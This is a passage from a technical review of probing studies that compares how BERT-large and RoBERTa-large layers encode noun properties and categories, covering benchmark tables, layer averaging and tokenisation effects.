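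As a baseline for mention vectors, Zhao and colleagues gave every word a random vector and represented each mention by the average of the random vectors in its sentence. This scored 0.630, nearly as much as BERT's first block. The classifier had over two million training sentences, enough to learn which words tend to occur near mentions of people and which near mentions of places. Averaging pretrained vectors from fastText, an older word-vector method, scored 0.707, which BERT doesn't clearly exceed until layer 4. A good part of the class information in the lowest layers could therefore come from rough information about which words are in the sentence.

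In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues limited how many neighbouring words BERT could see. With none, every layer did about equally badly, so processing a word through more layers doesn't help without context. Two to four words on each side brought most of the improvement, and higher layers gained more than lower ones from longer context. In "The Azande speak Zande", for example, the classifier needs "speak" to tell that "Zande" is a language and not a people. These results suggest that accuracy rises with depth mostly because the layers use context, and less because they assemble split words.

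Unlike the first study, this one includes an error estimate. For the word vectors of the top six layers, Zhao and colleagues trained the classifiers five times from different random starting points. The means for layers 7 to 12 are 0.791, 0.801, 0.807, 0.808, 0.808 and 0.805, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. Layers 9 to 11 are indistinguishable, but the small drop at layer 12 is probably real. The five runs used the same words and sentences, so they don't measure how much a different sample would change the results.

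In both studies, accuracy rises steeply, then varies little over many layers and, for word vectors, falls slightly at the last layer. BERT-base shows no dip, and its best layers are about 80% to 90% of the way up, whereas BERT-large first peaks less than 40% of the way up. Model size, the type of probe or the labels could explain this difference. In Wiki-PSE, four classes (person, location, organisation and art) make up 74% of the test combinations, while living things, food and body parts together make up 3%. The Wiki-PSE result is therefore mainly about proper names, whose class often depends on the sentence. "Roberta", for example, can be a woman, a town or a musical. The class of the common nouns in the other benchmarks depends less on context.

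The profile also applies only to BERT as Google released it. Most users train it further for a particular task, and Zhao and colleagues repeated the test after such training. When they trained BERT to label parts of speech, the lower layers hardly changed, but the original classifiers' F1 on the top layer dropped from 0.835 to 0.072 on the development data. New classifiers trained on the changed vectors reached 0.735, so most of the class information was still there but had moved to different directions in the vectors.

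### Other measures of depth

Two more studies of BERT each support one of the peaks. *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (2021) trained probes on multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers, to predict each word's depth in WordNet's tree of categories and the distances in that tree between words in the same sentence. The probes did best at layer 5, which is about as high in the network as layer 10 of the 24 in BERT-large, close to the first peak. Grammatical structure was easiest to recover at layer 7, so category information peaked before syntax, the reverse of the order in the pipeline picture.

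*Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020) predicted how people rate words on a fixed list of semantic features. Later layers generally did better, which broadly matches X-McRae, where the top score comes late. But middle layers did best on some features, which suggests that "properties" cover more than one kind of information, with different best layers.

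Unlike BERT, GPT-2 reads from left to right and learns to predict the next word. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, tested a version with 24 layers, the same number as BERT-large, and left BERT out because it doesn't read in one direction. They also averaged over up to 500 sentences per word and used the CSLB norms, but with different classifiers and a lower limit of five nouns per property.

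GPT-2's average F1 rose through the network to a high of 45.7 at layer 21 and fell at the last layer. It had no early peak, unlike BERT-large on the same norms. Derby and colleagues also scored each type of property separately. Taxonomic properties, such as "is a fruit", reached an F1 of 62.8, against 37.7 to 44.0 for visual, functional and other properties, and every type did best between layers 21 and 23. So in GPT-2, categories are easier to read than other properties but become readable at about the same depth. The early appearance of properties in BERT may therefore be specific to BERT or to how its benchmarks were built.

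## How RoBERTa's layers differ from BERT's

Li and colleagues ran the same five tests on RoBERTa-large. The table gives the MAP on the test nouns for the same layers as before. The figures in brackets are RoBERTa-large's MAP minus BERT-large's at the same layer, so a negative figure means BERT does better.

| Layer | X-McRae | CSLB | Morrow | WordNet | BabelNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9 (−29.2) | 36.6 (−19.9) | 31.5 (−23.2) | 45.6 (+12.3) | 33.0 (+3.7) |
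| 1 | 37.2 (−27.3) | 37.8 (−20.8) | 48.3 (−13.8) | 41.4 (+7.7) | 33.2 (−0.6) |
| 4 | 50.7 (−17.4) | 46.2 (−14.8) | 66.0 (−2.7) | 44.7 (+5.6) | 37.0 (−1.6) |
| 9 | 65.3 (−5.6) | 59.4 (−3.7) | 78.2 (−0.3) | 51.3 (+4.2) | 43.7 (+0.9) |
| 13 | 66.0 (−5.0) | 60.3 (−0.8) | 77.3 (+4.0) | 50.9 (+6.8) | 42.3 (+1.4) |
| 18 | 65.8 (−6.4) | 58.9 (−3.9) | 79.4 (+2.5) | 51.3 (+5.7) | 42.4 (+0.2) |
| 22 | 67.7 (−2.7) | 59.4 (−3.7) | 77.2 (−1.2) | 52.2 (+5.8) | 42.9 (−1.4) |
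| 24 | 65.2 (−4.2) | 57.2 (−4.2) | 75.2 (−0.7) | 53.0 (+10.5) | 41.2 (+0.2) |

### A low start and a steep climb

RoBERTa starts far below BERT on X-McRae, CSLB and Morrow. On the two property benchmarks, its first three layers even score below GloVe.

Most of the improvement comes between layers 3 and 8, where MAP rises from 43.6 to 64.0 on X-McRae and from 56.0 to 77.8 on Morrow. This is about two thirds of the total rise from layer 1 to the best layer. Between layers 8 and 23, scores vary by less than three points on every benchmark except X-McRae, where they continue to rise slowly, reaching 69.2 at layer 23. Scores on the X-McRae tuning nouns peak at layer 19, so the later peak in the test may be partly due to chance.

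BERT-large's dip around layers 12 to 14 hardly shows in RoBERTa. Scores on Morrow, WordNet and BabelNet each fall by about two points at that depth, which is within the noise, and scores on the WordNet tuning nouns don't dip. Since the two models have the same architecture, the dip probably comes from something in BERT's training or vocabulary.

RoBERTa's low start also limits what we can conclude about properties from the BERT results. RoBERTa doesn't match the X-McRae score of BERT's input embeddings, 69.1, until layer 23. By layer 8, it is within two points of its best score on Morrow's everyday categories but still five points below its best on X-McRae. So properties don't always become readable at lower layers than categories, even in models trained to predict masked words.

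### The last layer

From layer 23 to layer 24, RoBERTa's MAP falls by 4.0 points on X-McRae, 2.3 on CSLB, 2.1 on BabelNet and 1.4 on Morrow. On WordNet it rises by 1.1, which makes the last layer the best of all 24. For the tuning nouns, MAP also rises on WordNet and falls on X-McRae, CSLB and Morrow, but it does not fall on BabelNet.

A drop near the top is common in models of this family. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) probed the 12-layer versions of BERT and two related models, XLNet and ELECTRA, on five tasks such as labelling entities and semantic roles. Their score reflects both how accurate a probe becomes and how much effort it needs to learn the labels. The score rose towards the middle layers and fell towards the last one in all three models. They suggest that the last layers of BERT and XLNet have to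 turn a vector full of context back into a form from which the model can recover the original word.

RoBERTa has the same training task as BERT, so this could apply to it too, and might explain the rise on WordNet. RoBERTa's input embeddings do unusually well on WordNet and badly on properties. If the last layer moves back towards them, it may share those strengths and weaknesses. This is a guess, and Li and colleagues don't discuss the rise.

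Measuring how much the vectors change between layers does little to explain how the two models differ. *SBERT-WK* (2020) compared each word's vectors at different layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. BERT and RoBERTa showed similar patterns in the lower and middle layers, although their accuracy on properties differs most in the lower layers. RoBERTa's vectors also changed less than those of the other models over the last several layers, yet its X-McRae score falls by four points from one layer to the next. Vectors can evidently keep much the same direction while a property becomes easier or harder to read from them.

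### Which differences exceed the noise

The next table compares each model's best layer, chosen in two ways. The first pair of columns shows the highest test score. The second pair shows the test score of the layer that did best on the tuning nouns. Layer numbers are in brackets.

| Benchmark | BERT, highest | RoBERTa, highest | BERT, chosen by tuning | RoBERTa, chosen by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
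| X-McRae | 72.2 (18) | 69.2 (23) | 70.4 (22) | 65.2 (19) |
| CSLB | 63.5 (7, 21) | 60.5 (10) | 62.7 (6) | 60.5 (10) |
| Morrow | 78.5 (9) | 79.5 (17) | 78.5 (9) | 79.0 (10) |
| WordNet | 47.1 (9) | 53.0 (24) | 46.7 (8) | 53.0 (24) |
| BabelNet | 44.3 (22) | 43.7 (9) | 43.4 (8) | 43.4 (8) |

BERT leads on both property benchmarks and RoBERTa leads on both category benchmarks. However, a gap of about two points could be due to chance, and RoBERTa leads by only one point on Morrow. On Morrow's tuning nouns, BERT's best layer is ahead by a point. The BabelNet result is also unclear, because the two models' best layers are almost level in the test but RoBERTa's is 3.4 points ahead on the tuning nouns.

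The other three leads are more reliable. BERT beats RoBERTa on X-McRae and CSLB at all 24 layers, and RoBERTa beats BERT on WordNet at all 24. The same is true for the tuning nouns. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and a lucky sample of sentences or negatives could help one model at every layer. But the WordNet lead is also large, at 4.2 points or more on every layer. Even the better of BERT's two reported last-layer results, 45.6, is 7.4 points below RoBERTa's. BERT's three-point lead on CSLB is the least certain of these three.

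RoBERTa does no better than skip-gram on WordNet, scoring 53.0 against 53.2. On Morrow, 16 of RoBERTa's layers beat skip-gram, compared with 11 of BERT's, but none of RoBERTa's layers beat it on BabelNet. On the property benchmarks, BERT's input embeddings already beat skip-gram, while RoBERTa takes six layers to do so.

### A near tie on human ratings

A second comparison of the two models found almost no difference. In *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, Turton, Vinson and Smith used 535 words that people had rated from 0 to 6 on 65 features, such as colour, taste and harm. They averaged each word's vectors over 250 random sentences and trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict each rating. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for.

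The best single layer scored 0.679 for BERT-large and 0.674 for RoBERTa-large. With the best layer chosen separately for each feature, both models scored 0.692. Results varied far more between features than between models. R² was about 0.8 for shape and 0.3 for slowness, and features that were hard to predict from one model tended to be hard to predict from the others.

Which model did better depended on the test sentences. Turton and colleagues repeated the test with ten hand-picked sentences per word, all using the sense that people seemed to have rated, such as "arm" for the limb and not the weapon. Both models improved, and RoBERTa's best layer overtook BERT's, 0.741 to 0.729.

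In another test, Turton and colleagues gave the models pairs such as "abrasive lava" and "abrasive sandpaper" and predicted sensory ratings of the first word. BERT scored 0.729 and RoBERTa 0.717. When they averaged each first word's vectors over its two pairs, which removes most of the effect of context, BERT's lead grew from 0.012 to 0.051. This result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that BERT leads on properties, though it covers only five features.

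The choice of probe may explain why the lead mostly disappears in the main test. Turton and colleagues trained a flexible network on about 500 words for each feature, while a linear classifier for a small CSLB class learns from 18. A flexible probe can use information that a linear one may miss. In a pilot study for *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that probes with hidden layers scored much higher than linear ones even on a RoBERTa model with random weights. RoBERTa may therefore carry about as much property information as BERT but in a form harder for a linear classifier to use.

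### The puzzle of the input embeddings

The strangest results are at layer 0, where RoBERTa's input embeddings score lower than BERT's on X-McRae (39.9 against 69.1) but higher on WordNet (45.6 against 33.3). Li and colleagues don't explain either gap.

RoBERTa's input embeddings do worse than BERT's on the three benchmarks with fewer than 900 nouns and better on the two with more than 12,000. This is not because BERT's specialise in properties and RoBERTa's in categories, since Morrow's labels are categories and RoBERTa scores only 31.5 there, about ten points above chance and 23 below BERT. A larger benchmark gives each classifier more nouns to learn from and contains more rare words, which the models have to split into pieces. Either difference could matter more than what the labels mean.

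RoBERTa's vocabulary treats the space before a word as part of the word. *Code for extracting word embeddings from RoBERTa* (macleginn, 2021), a short programming note, gives the example "I say geography". The software puts a symbol for the space before "say" and "geography" but not before "I", which opens the text. The word "geography" is therefore a different string when it follows a space than when it doesn't, and the two strings don't share an input embedding.

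Looking up a bare noun in RoBERTa gives the version without the leading space. That version is much rarer in ordinary text, so its embedding may be worse, and the vocabulary may not contain it as a single piece. This would hurt common nouns most, since they are the most likely to have a well-trained piece of their own. The three small benchmarks consist largely of common nouns. Li and colleagues don't say whether they included the space.

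RoBERTa's input embeddings may be better than these scores suggest. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) took layer-0 vectors from words in real sentences, where most words follow a space, and compared the similarities between the vectors with people's similarity judgements. On two of their four word lists, layer 0 was RoBERTa-large's best layer, and its correlations with the judgements were close to those of BERT-large's best layers (0.496 against 0.504, and 0.380 against 0.369). The task is different, but vectors with little information about meaning couldn't do this well.

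A missing space at look-up can't be the whole explanation, though, because RoBERTa's X-McRae scores are just as low at layers 1 and 2, where the vectors come from whole sentences. Missing spaces could explain those scores only if the spaces were also missing from the sentences, for example because a program fed the words to RoBERTa's tokeniser one at a time. Li and colleagues published their code, so rerunning it with and without the spaces would settle whether missing spaces lower the scores. The typical size of the effect is unknown. According to *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), no earlier work had systematically tested leading spaces for word vectors from text-embedding models.

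RoBERTa may lead on WordNet because the training negatives put BERT at a disadvantage. They come from BERT's vocabulary, so BERT never splits them, and its classifiers can learn to recognise split words instead of the category. RoBERTa has a different vocabulary and splits some of the negatives too, so splitting is a less useful cue for its classifiers. Masking removes the difference between split and whole words, and with masked nouns, BERT's last layer scores higher than RoBERTa's on WordNet (66.5 vs. 62.3).

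This could also explain the smaller lead on BabelNet, but not the gap on X-McRae, which has its own negatives. To test this explanation, researchers could choose negatives that each model splits as often as the positives, and score split and whole nouns separately. How the pieces are combined seems to matter less. Turton and colleagues tried the first piece, the last piece and the average of all pieces, and the best layer's R² changed by at most 0.014 for the 12-layer versions of BERT and RoBERTa. However, this result may not apply to layer 0, because the network has had several layers to combine the pieces by the time it reaches the best layer.

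Capital letters might add to RoBERTa's lead over BERT on WordNet above layer 0. The WordNet benchmark includes place names such as Vienna and Innsbruck, and a capital is a good clue that a noun names a person or place. RoBERTa's input keeps the capitals of such names in a sentence, while the uncased BERT's input does not. Google also released a version of BERT-large that keeps capitals, so running the same test on it would show how much they contribute.

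RoBERTa's word vectors point in very similar directions. In a study of social bias, Bommasani and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between names of professions and gendered words such as "daughter" and "he". At layer 6 it was 0.79 for RoBERTa-large and 0.23 for BERT-large. If the differences between nouns are small compared with what all the vectors have in common, a linear classifier trained on few examples may not use those differences well. That would fit the poor results on the small benchmarks. But RoBERTa is already ahead of BERT on Morrow by layer 6, so similar directions don't prevent a good score. Rescaling every dimension to the same mean and spread before training would test whether the similarity matters at layer 0.

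RoBERTa's larger and more varied training text should have helped it learn the properties of everyday objects, if it had any effect. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu and colleagues trained new copies of the 12-layer RoBERTa and tested them throughout training, with questions such as which word is missing from "You can use ___ to bathe your dog". The copies learned commonsense facts more slowly than grammar. Tripling the amount of Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 GB made little difference, but a 36 GB mix of Wikipedia, news and stories improved results on every kind of knowledge tested. These results make it unlikely that the extra training text caused RoBERTa to learn less about everyday objects. However, the tests used the model's predictions, not its input embeddings, so they don't rule out an effect at layer 0.

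The lack of next-sentence prediction is an even less likely cause. XLNet is also trained without this task, but Fayyaz and colleagues found that its linguistic information sits in lower layers than BERT's. In RoBERTa, a linear classifier needs higher layers than in BERT to detect properties. XLNet's main training task is also different, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would need two models with the same vocabulary and training text, one trained with next-sentence prediction and one without. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large differ in vocabulary and training text as well as in the use of next-sentence prediction.

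## What averaging the first layers shows

The scores so far each come from a single layer. Averaging several layers also gives a single vector for a word like "banana", without having to pick the best layer. Vulić and colleagues found that averages over the lower layers made better word vectors than any single layer. When Li and colleagues averaged layers on the noun benchmarks, BERT gained almost nothing and RoBERTa got slightly worse.

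### How much each layer counts

The cumulative average is the mean of a word's vectors over the first ℓ layers:

c_ℓ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_ℓ) / ℓ

where x_k is the word vector at layer k. Li and colleagues start at layer 1, while Vulić and colleagues also include the input embedding, x₀.

Because each block adds to the vector it receives, x_k = x₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_k, where Δⱼ is the change that block j makes. The change Δⱼ is part of layer j and every layer above it, so it appears in ℓ − j + 1 of the ℓ vectors. The average is therefore

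c_ℓ = x₀ + Σⱼ ((ℓ − j + 1)/ℓ) Δⱼ

When all 24 layers are averaged (ℓ = 24), the first block's change has a weight of 1, the twelfth's 0.54 and the last one's 0.04. In layer 24, all the changes have equal weight, so averaging reduces the influence of the upper blocks. The 24 weights add up to 12.5, so the average contains about as much change as a vector from halfway up the network. It also keeps the input embedding at full weight, even if layer 0 isn't included in the average.

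The formula only approximates what each block contributes, because layer normalisation also rescales the output of earlier blocks. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) worked out the exact sum for the 12-layer BERT, in which every later normalisation multiplies each earlier part. They then measured each part's share of the final vector, with all shares adding up to one. The input embedding dominates at first, but its share falls to 0.045 at layer 12. Averaging the lower layers with the top one brings some of it back. Mickus and colleagues think this decline explains why lower layers do better on tests of words in general, such as those of Vulić and colleagues.

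A plain mean also gives more influence to layers with longer vectors. Fayyaz and colleagues found that vector lengths are nearly the same across BERT's layers, but XLNet's input embeddings are far shorter than its other vectors. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, included the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa and found that the input embeddings and last-layer vectors clearly differ in length from those in the layers between.

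They also showed that the length of a word vector depends on how much the word's mentions vary. At layer 6 of the 12-layer BERT, the mention vectors of "once" and "winked" have similar mean squared lengths, 494 and 486, but the squared length of the word vector is 240 for "once" and 405 for "winked". The vector for "once" is shorter because its mention vectors point in more varied directions and partly cancel out when averaged. A layer can therefore count for more in one word's average than in another's. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest scaling the layers to equal length before mixing them, which neither Li and colleagues nor Vulić and colleagues mention.

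### Five tests in six languages

Vulić and colleagues used a separate 12-layer BERT for each of six languages: English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish. They made vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words in each language, either by giving the model the word alone or by averaging the word's vectors over 10 or 100 sentences.

The researchers tested the vectors in five ways. For similarity, they measured the rank correlation between the cosine similarities of 1,888 word pairs and people's ratings. For analogy, they answered 99,200 questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors. For translation, they learned a linear map between two languages from 5,000 word pairs and checked how high it ranked the right translations of 2,000 other words. For retrieval, they used the mapped vectors to find documents in one language with queries in another.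 For relation prediction, they trained a neural network to classify word pairs as synonyms, opposites, a kind and its subkind, a part and its whole, or unrelated.

In all nine combinations of test and language with reported single-layer scores, the best layer is between 1 and 5. For English similarity, the score falls from 0.513 at layer 1 to 0.361 at layer 9, then rises to 0.390 at layer 12. The table compares single layers with averages over layers for translation and retrieval, using 100 sentences per word. Layer numbers are in brackets.

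| Test | Best single layer | Layer 12 | Average of 0–6 | Average of 0–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English–German | 0.400 (3) | 0.287 | 0.504 | 0.542 |
| Translation, English–Finnish | 0.369 (4) | 0.192 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| Translation, German–Finnish | 0.303 (5) | 0.236 | 0.373 | 0.401 |
| Retrieval, English–German | 0.060 (1, 3) | 0.038 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| Retrieval, English–Finnish | 0.040 (1) | 0.007 | 0.087 | 0.076 |
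| Retrieval, German–Finnish | 0.057 (1) | 0.030 | 0.132 | 0.105 |

Averaging beats the best single layer in every row, often by a wide margin. For English similarity, however, the best average scores 0.518, only 0.005 more than layer 1 alone.

Whether the high layers help depends on the test. English similarity scores decline slowly once the average extends past layer 4, and two of the three retrieval scores fall when it includes layers 7 to 12. But translation improves for all three language pairs in the table, and English analogy scores rise each time more layers are added to the average.

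Vulić and colleagues also averaged the upper layers. On similarity, the average of the lower layers up to layer 6 scored 0.561, and the average of what they call the top six layers scored 0.218. Their detailed results for the other tests show that this second average covered layers 6 to 12. These scores are averaged over languages, so they can't be compared directly with the English scores above. The words were also given to the model alone, which puts the upper layers at a disadvantage. In English–German translation, for example, layer 12 scores 0.104 for words on their own and 0.287 with 100 sentences.

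The advantage of the lower layers almost disappears in relation prediction. For English words given alone, layers 0 to 2 score 0.688 and layer 12 scores 0.683. Over five training runs, layers 0 to 6 score 0.699 (standard deviation 0.007) and layers 6 to 12 score 0.704 (standard deviation 0.015). In German, the lower half is ahead by only 0.019. Relation prediction is the test closest to the category benchmarks, because it includes the "is a kind of" relation and because a trained classifier selects which parts of the vectors to use.

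### Little gain on the noun benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared the best single layer with the best cumulative average, using the tuning nouns to choose both. The table gives the MAP on the test nouns.

| Benchmark | BERT, single layer | BERT, average | RoBERTa, single layer | RoBERTa, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-McRae | 70.4 | 70.6 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| CSLB | 62.7 | 63.3 | 60.5 | 58.9 |
| Morrow | 78.5 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
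| WordNet | 46.7 | 46.6 | 53.0 | 51.3 |
| BabelNet | 43.4 | 42.6 | 43.4 | 43.1 |

For BERT, the two methods are within a point of each other on every benchmark but Morrow, where the average is 2.1 points worse. For RoBERTa, the average is worse on all five benchmarks, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Each of these gaps is small enough to be due to chance, and the five aren't fully independent, but there is no evidence that averaging helps RoBERTa.

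RoBERTa's weak bottom layers probably pull its averages down. On X-McRae, the average of all 24 layers scores 63.9, while each layer from 8 to 24 scores at least 64.0 on its own. The first few layers score between 37 and 51, and they stay in the average however many layers are added. BERT's first layers score much higher on that benchmark, so they lower the average less.

The average of all 24 layers usually did best in tuning. Vulić and colleagues advise averaging the lower layers instead, but the choice hardly matters. On X-McRae, BERT scores between 69.9 and 70.6 whether the average covers the first 10 layers, all 24, or any number in between. This stability helps anyone who has too few labelled nouns to choose a layer.

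Averaging looks better when compared with the last layer, which many people use by default. In the layer-by-layer results, BERT's average of all 24 layers scores higher than layer 24 on all five benchmarks, by 4.1 points on WordNet and by 0.5 to 1.9 on the others. RoBERTa's average scores higher than its last layer on three of the five. But the last layer is a weak baseline. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed 58 psycholinguistic features in ten language models and found that the last layer was rarely the best for a linear probe. They also found that the apparent location of a feature depends strongly on how researchers extract the vectors.

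### Why the curve keeps rising

On WordNet, BERT's single layers get worse after layer 9, but the cumulative average keeps improving up to layer 24. The table shows both scores, along with the mean of the single-layer scores up to each layer.

| ℓ | MAP of layer ℓ alone | Mean of the MAPs of layers 1 to ℓ | MAP of the average vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 5 | 40.5 | 37.6 | 38.9 |
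| 9 | 47.1 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| 13 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| 18 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 45.9 |
| 22 | 46.4 | 43.4 | 46.4 |
| 24 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 46.6 |

Someone who took the last column for a layer profile would conclude that category information builds up to the very top of the network. Layer 24 is actually the worst single layer since layer 5. Its weakness doesn't show because a new layer enters the average with a weight of only 1/ℓ:

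c_ℓ = ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ) c_(ℓ−1) + (1/ℓ) x_ℓ

Layer 2 makes up half of the average when it is added, but layer 24 makes up only a twenty-fourth. Equal changes in the curve therefore don't mean that layers contribute equally, and the highest point doesn't mark the layer with the most information.

Part of the rise is lag. The poor scores of the first layers weigh less as the average gets longer, and a running mean goes up as long as new values are above it. Between ℓ = 9 and ℓ = 24, the mean of the single-layer scores rises by 2.3 points, although it involves no mixing of vectors, while the average vector's score rises by 3.8 points. For RoBERTa on X-McRae, a single layer first passes 60 at layer 7, but the cumulative average only does so at ℓ = 12, so the cumulative curve would put the information five layers too high.

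Neighbouring layers also share much of their content, so the average follows the single layers even more closely. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of the output of a block's attention part comes from other words and how much from the vector already there. Other words account for only about 19% in the 12-layer BERT, 16% in the 12-layer RoBERTa and 15% in BERT-large. The measure leaves out the feed-forward part, which can also change the vector a good deal.

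Lag explains the direction of the curve better than its height, because averaging the vectors seems to raise scores in itself. On WordNet, the average of all 24 layers scores 46.6, 3.2 points above the mean of the single-layer scores and higher than every single layer except 8 and 9. On the other four benchmarks, BERT's average vector beats the mean score by between half a point and two points.

### Complementary information or less noise

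The layers might carry different information, so the average contains more than any one of them. Or they might carry much the same information, each mixed with irrelevant variation that partly cancels out in the average. In both cases the average would do better than the typical layer in it.

The translation results of Vulić and colleagues show that something other than lag can affect the score of an average. For English and German, layers 7 to 12 all score lower than any of layers 2 to 6. Adding them to the average lowers the mean of the single-layer scores from 0.372 to 0.336 but raises the score of the average vector from 0.504 to 0.542. The higher layers must therefore either supply something that the lower ones lack or cancel something that interferes.

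The noise is unlikely to come from having too few sentences. If it did, more sentences should help about as much as more layers. When Vulić and colleagues averaged layers 0 to 2, they got a mean translation score of 0.308 with both 10 and 100 sentences per word. Extending the average to layer 12 raised the score to 0.402 with 10 sentences and 0.407 with 100.

Simple arithmetic leads to the same conclusion for the noun benchmarks. The mention vectors that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured for "once" have a total variance of 254, and the word vector's squared length is 240. Averaging over n independent sentences reduces the error variance to 254/n, which is 25 for ten sentences and 0.5 for 500. For nouns with hundreds of sentences, little of this noise is left for layer averaging to remove. A word's vectors at different layers also come from the same sentences, so an unusual sentence can shift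 several of them in the same direction, and averaging the layers won't cancel that shift.

Rare nouns are a possible exception. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the spread among mentions of the same word, relative to the spread between words, grows with depth. The word vector for a noun with only ten example sentences should therefore be noisier in the upper layers than in the lower ones, so including the lower layers could help.

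Noise can also mean stable information unrelated to the label, such as spelling or grammatical role. A low layer may add this kind of noise instead of removing it. *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) used distances between BERT vectors to detect words whose meaning had changed over time. The results from combining layers 1 and 12 correlated strongly with word form (0.55 to 0.73 on three datasets), while the correlation for layers 9 to 12 was only 0.07 to 0.29. Converting words to their base form removed most of this influence, and the combination of layers 1 and 12 then gave the best results. This suggests that the low layer contributed useful information, but that differences in word form had obscured differences in meaning.

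The choice of layers doesn't always matter this much. *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (2020) summed all of BERT's layers, because concatenating them or using only some made no notable difference to the relative distances between vectors.

A linear classifier can use an average only in a restricted way. Its score for the average vector is

w · c_ℓ + b = (1/ℓ) Σ_k (w · x_k + b)

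which is the mean of the scores it would give to the separate layers, using the same weights w for each. If "edible" corresponds to one direction in layer 3 and another in layer 20, the classifier has to find a compromise. Concatenating the layers would let it learn separate weights for each, but with 24 layers the vector would have 24,576 numbers, far too many for a class with 18 training nouns.

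Averages over small groups of layers could help to separate the two explanations. If BERT benefits mainly from less noise, the average of layers 7 to 11 should do about as well as an average of five layers spread over the whole network, once all vectors have the same length. If the layers complement each other, the spread-out group should do better, provided that its layers are individually about as accurate as layers 7 to 11. Li and colleagues only report averages that start at layer 1, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

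Averaging from the top layer down is another useful check, as the relation prediction results show. From the bottom up, the English score starts at 0.688 for layers 0 to 2 and rises to 0.714 for all layers. From the top down, it starts at 0.683 for layer 12 and rises to the same 0.714. Together, the two curves suggest that both ends of the network carry much of the same information, whereas either curve alone would suggest that the layers added last were important.

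### Averaging helps again on word similarity

Li and colleagues' own results on averaging also conflict. Besides classifying nouns, they tested BERT-large on three lists of noun pairs, comparing the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors with human judgements. The table gives the rank correlations, multiplied by 100.

| Vectors | SemEval | SimLex | WordSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 71.1 | 40.9 | 79.3 |
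| BERT, input embeddings | 63.3 | 50.9 | 72.9 |
| BERT, last layer | 66.5 | 58.7 | 70.9 |
| BERT, average of all 24 layers | 78.4 | 57.8 | 82.6 |

Skip-gram beats the last layer on both SemEval and WordSim, but averaging the first layers raises the correlation by about 12 points on each, enough to overtake skip-gram. Averaging brings no comparable gain on the category benchmarks. It also doesn't help with every kind of similarity judgement, since on SimLex the average is 0.9 points worse than the last layer. SimLex raters were told to ignore mere association, such as that between a cup and coffee, while raters for the other two lists could give it some credit at the lower end of the scale.

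When Li and colleagues joined the averaged vectors end to end with skip-gram vectors, the correlation rose from 82.6 to 83.5 on WordSim but fell from 78.4 to 76.5 on SemEval and from 57.8 to 51 on SimLex. Cosine similarity uses the numbers in a vector without reweighting them, whereas a trained classifier could have given the less useful half a lower weight.

These results don't show how much of the gain comes from averaging, because Li and colleagues report no results on these lists for single layers between the input embeddings and the top layer. A well-chosen lower layer might do nearly as well as the average. In the English similarity test of Vulić and colleagues, moving from layer 12 to layer 1 raised the correlation by 0.123, and the best average raised it by only another 0.005.

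## Why word-similarity and word-identity tests favour lower layers

Vulić and colleagues concluded that BERT's lexical knowledge is mainly in its lower layers, but higher layers score better on most of Li and colleagues' noun benchmarks. "Lexical knowledge" covers several things, so tests of it can measure how well a vector identifies the word it came from, the other words that word resembles, its sense in the sentence, or the kind of thing it names.

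The table gives scores for the 12-layer BERT on all four questions. The word-identity scores come from *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the English word-similarity scores from Vulić and colleagues, the word-sense scores from *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?* (Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli, 2025), and the scores for kinds of thing from the word-vector test of Zhao and colleagues. "Bottom" is layer 1, except for identity, where it is the lowest layer tested. The scales differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

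| Question | Measure | Bottom | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word is it? | Accuracy | 0.858 | 0.665 | 0.507 | Bottom |
| Which words does it resemble? | Rank correlation | 0.513 | 0.459 | 0.390 | 1 |
| Which sense does it have? | F1 | 0.467 | 0.675 | 0.679 | 10 |
| What kind of thing is it? | F1 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 10 |

Identity and similarity scores fall with depth, while scores for senses and kinds rise until layer 10. This difference comes partly from what the tests measure and partly from how they compare vectors.

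### Word identity fades with depth

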